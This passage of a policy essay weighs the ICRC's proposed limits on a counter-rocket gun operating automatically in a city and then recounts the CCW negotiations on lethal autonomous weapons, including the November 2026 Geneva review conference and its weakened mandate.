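The ICRC's proposal would prohibit automatic mode in the city. The army could still use the gun if an operator approved each burst, because the gun would then be semi-autonomous. But an approved burst drops the same fragments on the same streets as an automatic one. With three to ten seconds of warning, the operator might notice that a supposed rocket is a helicopter, but could not check who is outside. Requiring approval for each burst would therefore reduce mistaken engagements more than incidental harm, and would probably let more rockets through.

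Better recognition has the same limitation. Suppose the gun in the city fires one burst at each of 50 real rockets and 10 false targets a year, and each burst has a 1 in 500 chance of seriously hurting someone on the ground. The expected number of people hurt is 60 ÷ 500 = 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years. Perfect recognition would eliminate the 10 false alarms and reduce this to 0.10, or one every ten years. If the army instead kept the old software but blocked the lines of fire over housing, and this cut the risk per burst to 1 in 5,000, the expected number would fall to 0.012, or about one every 83 years.

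These figures are invented, and they leave out people in the air. If even one of the false targets were a passenger helicopter, better recognition could save more lives than any change to the lines of fire. Blocking some lines of fire would also leave the base less protected from those directions.

Limiting the time a gun spends in automatic mode also helps. If radars elsewhere detect incoming fire and the crew switches the gun to automatic for two minutes at each of ten alarms a month, it is in that mode for 20 of the month's roughly 43,000 minutes. This should prevent nearly all false firings that happen at random times, but not those that happen during real attacks, when helicopters may be taking off and the radar has more debris to track.

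The example shows a gap between the ICRC's argument and its proposed limit. The argument is that a commander must be able to assess every possible strike. The commander in the city can still do much of this, because the gun fires only at objects heading for one base, and its lines of fire are known. Civilians nearby make the assessment harder but not impossible. The ICRC can reply that a city's population moves from hour to hour, and that damage to a power station or water main may affect people far from the gun. A simple prohibition is also easier to follow and check than a commander's estimate.

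The example is equally a problem for those who rely on existing law. Proportionality requires a new assessment after the move, and an honest one might lead the commander to block some lines of fire. But the exemption lets the army skip the directive's most demanding review at both sites, even though the number of people at risk is very different. The department could close this gap by requiring a senior review whenever an exempt weapon moves to a much more populated place, without banning the weapon there.

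### The road to the Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has 128 parties and five protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto.

Much of the work took place in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, provisionally described these weapons as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This is close to the American and ICRC definitions, but the group noted that no part of the text was agreed until all of it was.

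The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. A legal commentary on the report, EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". Türkiye's statement suggests a reason for the question, since a government can accept a text that mentions human control while denying that it adds any obligation.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol. Their proposal left the prohibitions and limits for negotiators to decide, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee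 chair proposes*, also reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, and cites the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The most detailed account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), is openly critical of the outcome and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

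A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", although few seemed to know what that meant. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed from the draft by half past three.

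Under the final wording, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. JURIST reports that governments will draft the instrument before deciding whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The mandate is a small advance on the previous one, which covered only elements for an instrument. The experts may still include limits on place, targets or supervision, but they are not required to, and any party can block the result.

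Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, and says both weakened the text during the week. But he reports specific objections on the final night only from Russia, whose delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States clearly prefers voluntary norms, but it is less clear whether it would have blocked a negotiating mandate if Russia had accepted one.

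The number of states that firmly wanted a treaty is also uncertain. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 supporters in its headline, but JURIST describes the same figure as states "supporting or open to" negotiations. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three quarters of its members, though some of those that are only open to talks might later reject strict limits.

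Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because the new mandate keeps Russia and the United States in the talks but lets either block a binding result.

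States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for antipersonnel mines in 1997, and adopt limits on place and supervision without Russian or American consent. But neither Russia nor the United States joined the Mine Ban Treaty. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind two of the armies whose choices matter most.
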